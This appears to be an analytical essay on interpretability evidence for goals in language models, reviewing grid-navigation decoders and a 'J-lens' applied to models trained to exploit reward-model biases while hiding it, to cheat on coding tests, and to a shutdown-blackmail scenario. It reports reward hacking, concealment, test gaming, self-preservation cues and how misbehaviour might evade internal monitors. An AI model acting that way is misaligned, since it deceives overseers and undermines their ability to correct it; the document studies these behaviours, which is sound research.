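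In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, grids written as text. The letter A marked the agent and G the goal. At each step, the model reasoned in writing and then chose a move.

Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference to the model's accuracy. This is evidence against the model following a simple habit such as "usually go right". But even when there was no door to open, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained how keys work and stressed that the model needed one to open a door.

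They then trained a small nonlinear network to decode the contents of each square from the model's activations. This decoder was right about 75% of the time before the model reasoned and about 60% afterwards. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. A linear decoder was only 39.1% accurate on grids where the nonlinear one was 75.7% accurate, so the nonlinear decoder may have done some of the computation itself.

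The decoded maps could help explain the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map, so the model may have pursued the goal with an inaccurate picture of the grid. However, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did (about 87% versus 82.5%). Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the real grid, depending on its size. A useful control would be to give the maps random errors of a similar size and count the mistakes they appear to explain.

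Another decoder predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model's reasoning and 66.5% using activations from after it, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the earlier activations gave better predictions. With them, the decoder got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because routes often repeat the same move. The improvement in predicting the first move is unsurprising, because the model may already have written down its choice in its reasoning.

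To test whether the model used this information, Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once always changed it, but doing this to the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. The experiments therefore don't locate a target inside the model, and the researchers leave the causal question open.

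The position of G might also be decodable because G is in the prompt. One could check by keeping the grid and asking the model to count the walls or stay away from G. If the decoder found G just as well, it would be detecting the topic of a goal, or at most an operand that the model can use for different tasks.

### Repeating or switching a choice

The repeat-or-switch experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* changed a strategy instead of a destination. Swapping the directions for "repeat" and "switch" reversed Claude's choice between A and B after both happy and sad outcomes, so the swap probably didn't just disrupt the model.

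The outside review of the J-lens found this experiment especially convincing. The strategy appeared at the prompt's final full stop, where just predicting the next word would not obviously require representing "switch". But the directions could still be pushes towards A and B, since the last choice was always A.

Even if they do encode strategies, a strategy is different from an objective. The objective here would be something like "choose what makes you happy", and the right strategy depends on both that objective and the outcome:

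| Change | Happy outcome | Sad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | repeat | switch |
| Insert "switch" | switch | switch |
| Reverse the objective | switch | repeat |

Gurnee and colleagues got the results in the bottom row by making two different changes, inserting "switch" in one prompt and "repeat" in the other. A direction for the objective should produce both results with a single change.

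### Words from models with hidden objectives

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the J-lens to models deliberately trained to misbehave. Marks and colleagues had trained one of these to believe that reward models, which score answers during training, have biases such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

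At the start of the trained model's answers, the J-lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias" on all three kinds of prompt: unrelated questions, requests that touched on a bias, and questions about the model itself. Neither word appeared with the J-lens on a comparison model without this training, or with the logit lens on the trained model.

This is a useful clue for an investigator, but it doesn't establish that the words represent a driving objective. They appeared even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?", where none of the biases would help in choosing an answer. Training on so much material about reward models may have made the topic permanently active. The outside review praised the result highly but raised a similar concern, that training on a narrow subject can keep that subject active in a model all the time.

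To test for a target, we could remove the "reward" and "bias" directions and see whether the model stops exploiting several different biases. We could also tell the model about a new bias. A model with the objective of pleasing reward models should start exploiting it, while a model with only a habit of adding chocolate should not.

The other case was a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. Gurnee and colleagues used 40 coding prompts, half of which included a test for the code to pass. They forced each answer to begin with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the J-lens output at that token.

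| Stage of training | Deception words in the J-lens |
| --- | --- |
| Comparison model | Almost none |
| After reading documents about cheating | Many |
| After reinforcement learning on coding tasks | More |
| After safety training | Fewer than at the previous stage |

The words were already common before reinforcement learning rewarded the model for cheating. The documents may have given the model a disposition to cheat, but they also made cheating a familiar topic in connection with code. The increase after reinforcement learning is better evidence of a link with behaviour. But "secretly" and "trick" describe how someone acts rather than what they want to achieve, so if these directions do influence the model, they may encode a strategy that could serve many objectives.

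For both models, Gurnee and colleagues report only what the lens showed. They tested the effect of removing directions in a third model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They first trained it to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The trained model was more honest in reports about software bugs that an agent had invented, even though nobody asked it to reflect. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while removing them from the original model had no effect.

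This is stronger evidence than a readout, because the directions affected what the trained model did. They may represent honesty as an objective or work more like a reminder to consider it. A similar experiment on role-play with hidden deceptive instructions reversed only part of the improvement, so other directions or processes probably contribute.

### Words without motives and motives without words

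The same word in a J-lens readout can describe the model's own intention or someone else's. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the J-lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection". The model seems to have recognised an attempt to manipulate it. The J-lens also showed "fake" and "fraud" in the model trained to cheat, so a monitor that treated "fraud" as a sign of bad intent would also flag a model that had detected someone else's fraud.

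Even words that clearly concern the model's own situation may not represent motives. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model answered, the J-lens showed "leverage", "survival" and "threatening". Yet the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The words may have reflected the model's understanding of the story, or an option it considered and rejected.

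The J-lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" in this test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. They conclude that recognising the test had helped prevent blackmail. According to the outside review, this conclusion calls for caution because the researchers judged the intervention by the text the model went on to write. Removing the directions may simply have made the model less likely to write that the situation was a test, and what a model has already written affects what it does next. The share of runs in which the model explicitly called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%.

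This probably isn't the whole explanation. In about 52 of the original runs, the model never mentioned a test but still didn't attempt blackmail. If the true rate in those runs had been 7%, as it was after the intervention, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 independent runs would be only about 2%. A more direct check would be to stop the model from mentioning a test without changing its activations. The experiment concerns what held the model back, and it doesn't show that "survival" would have been the motive for blackmail.

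A preference can also be present without controlling the answer. When researchers forced Claude to begin an answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected, "BUT" appeared prominently in the J-lens, yet the model still argued for the forced choice 88% of the time. The readout may have detected a real conflict with the model's preferences, but it would have poorly predicted what the model did next.

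The opposite error is to infer that a network has no goal because no word for it appears. Claude can break lines at the right width without any numbers appearing in the J-lens, and the Sokoban network prefers short routes without representing their length. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour could bypass the J-space in the same way. The lens might detect such a behaviour at first but miss it once it becomes habitual.

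This makes the drop in deception words after safety training hard to interpret. The training made the cheating model behave well in chat-like tests, but the model still misbehaved on longer agentic coding tasks. Fewer deception words could mean a weaker disposition to cheat, or one that depends less on anything the lens can detect. Measuring both the words and the cheating on the same tasks throughout training would help distinguish these. If the words faded while the cheating continued, the lens would have stopped detecting a behaviour that the training hadn't removed.
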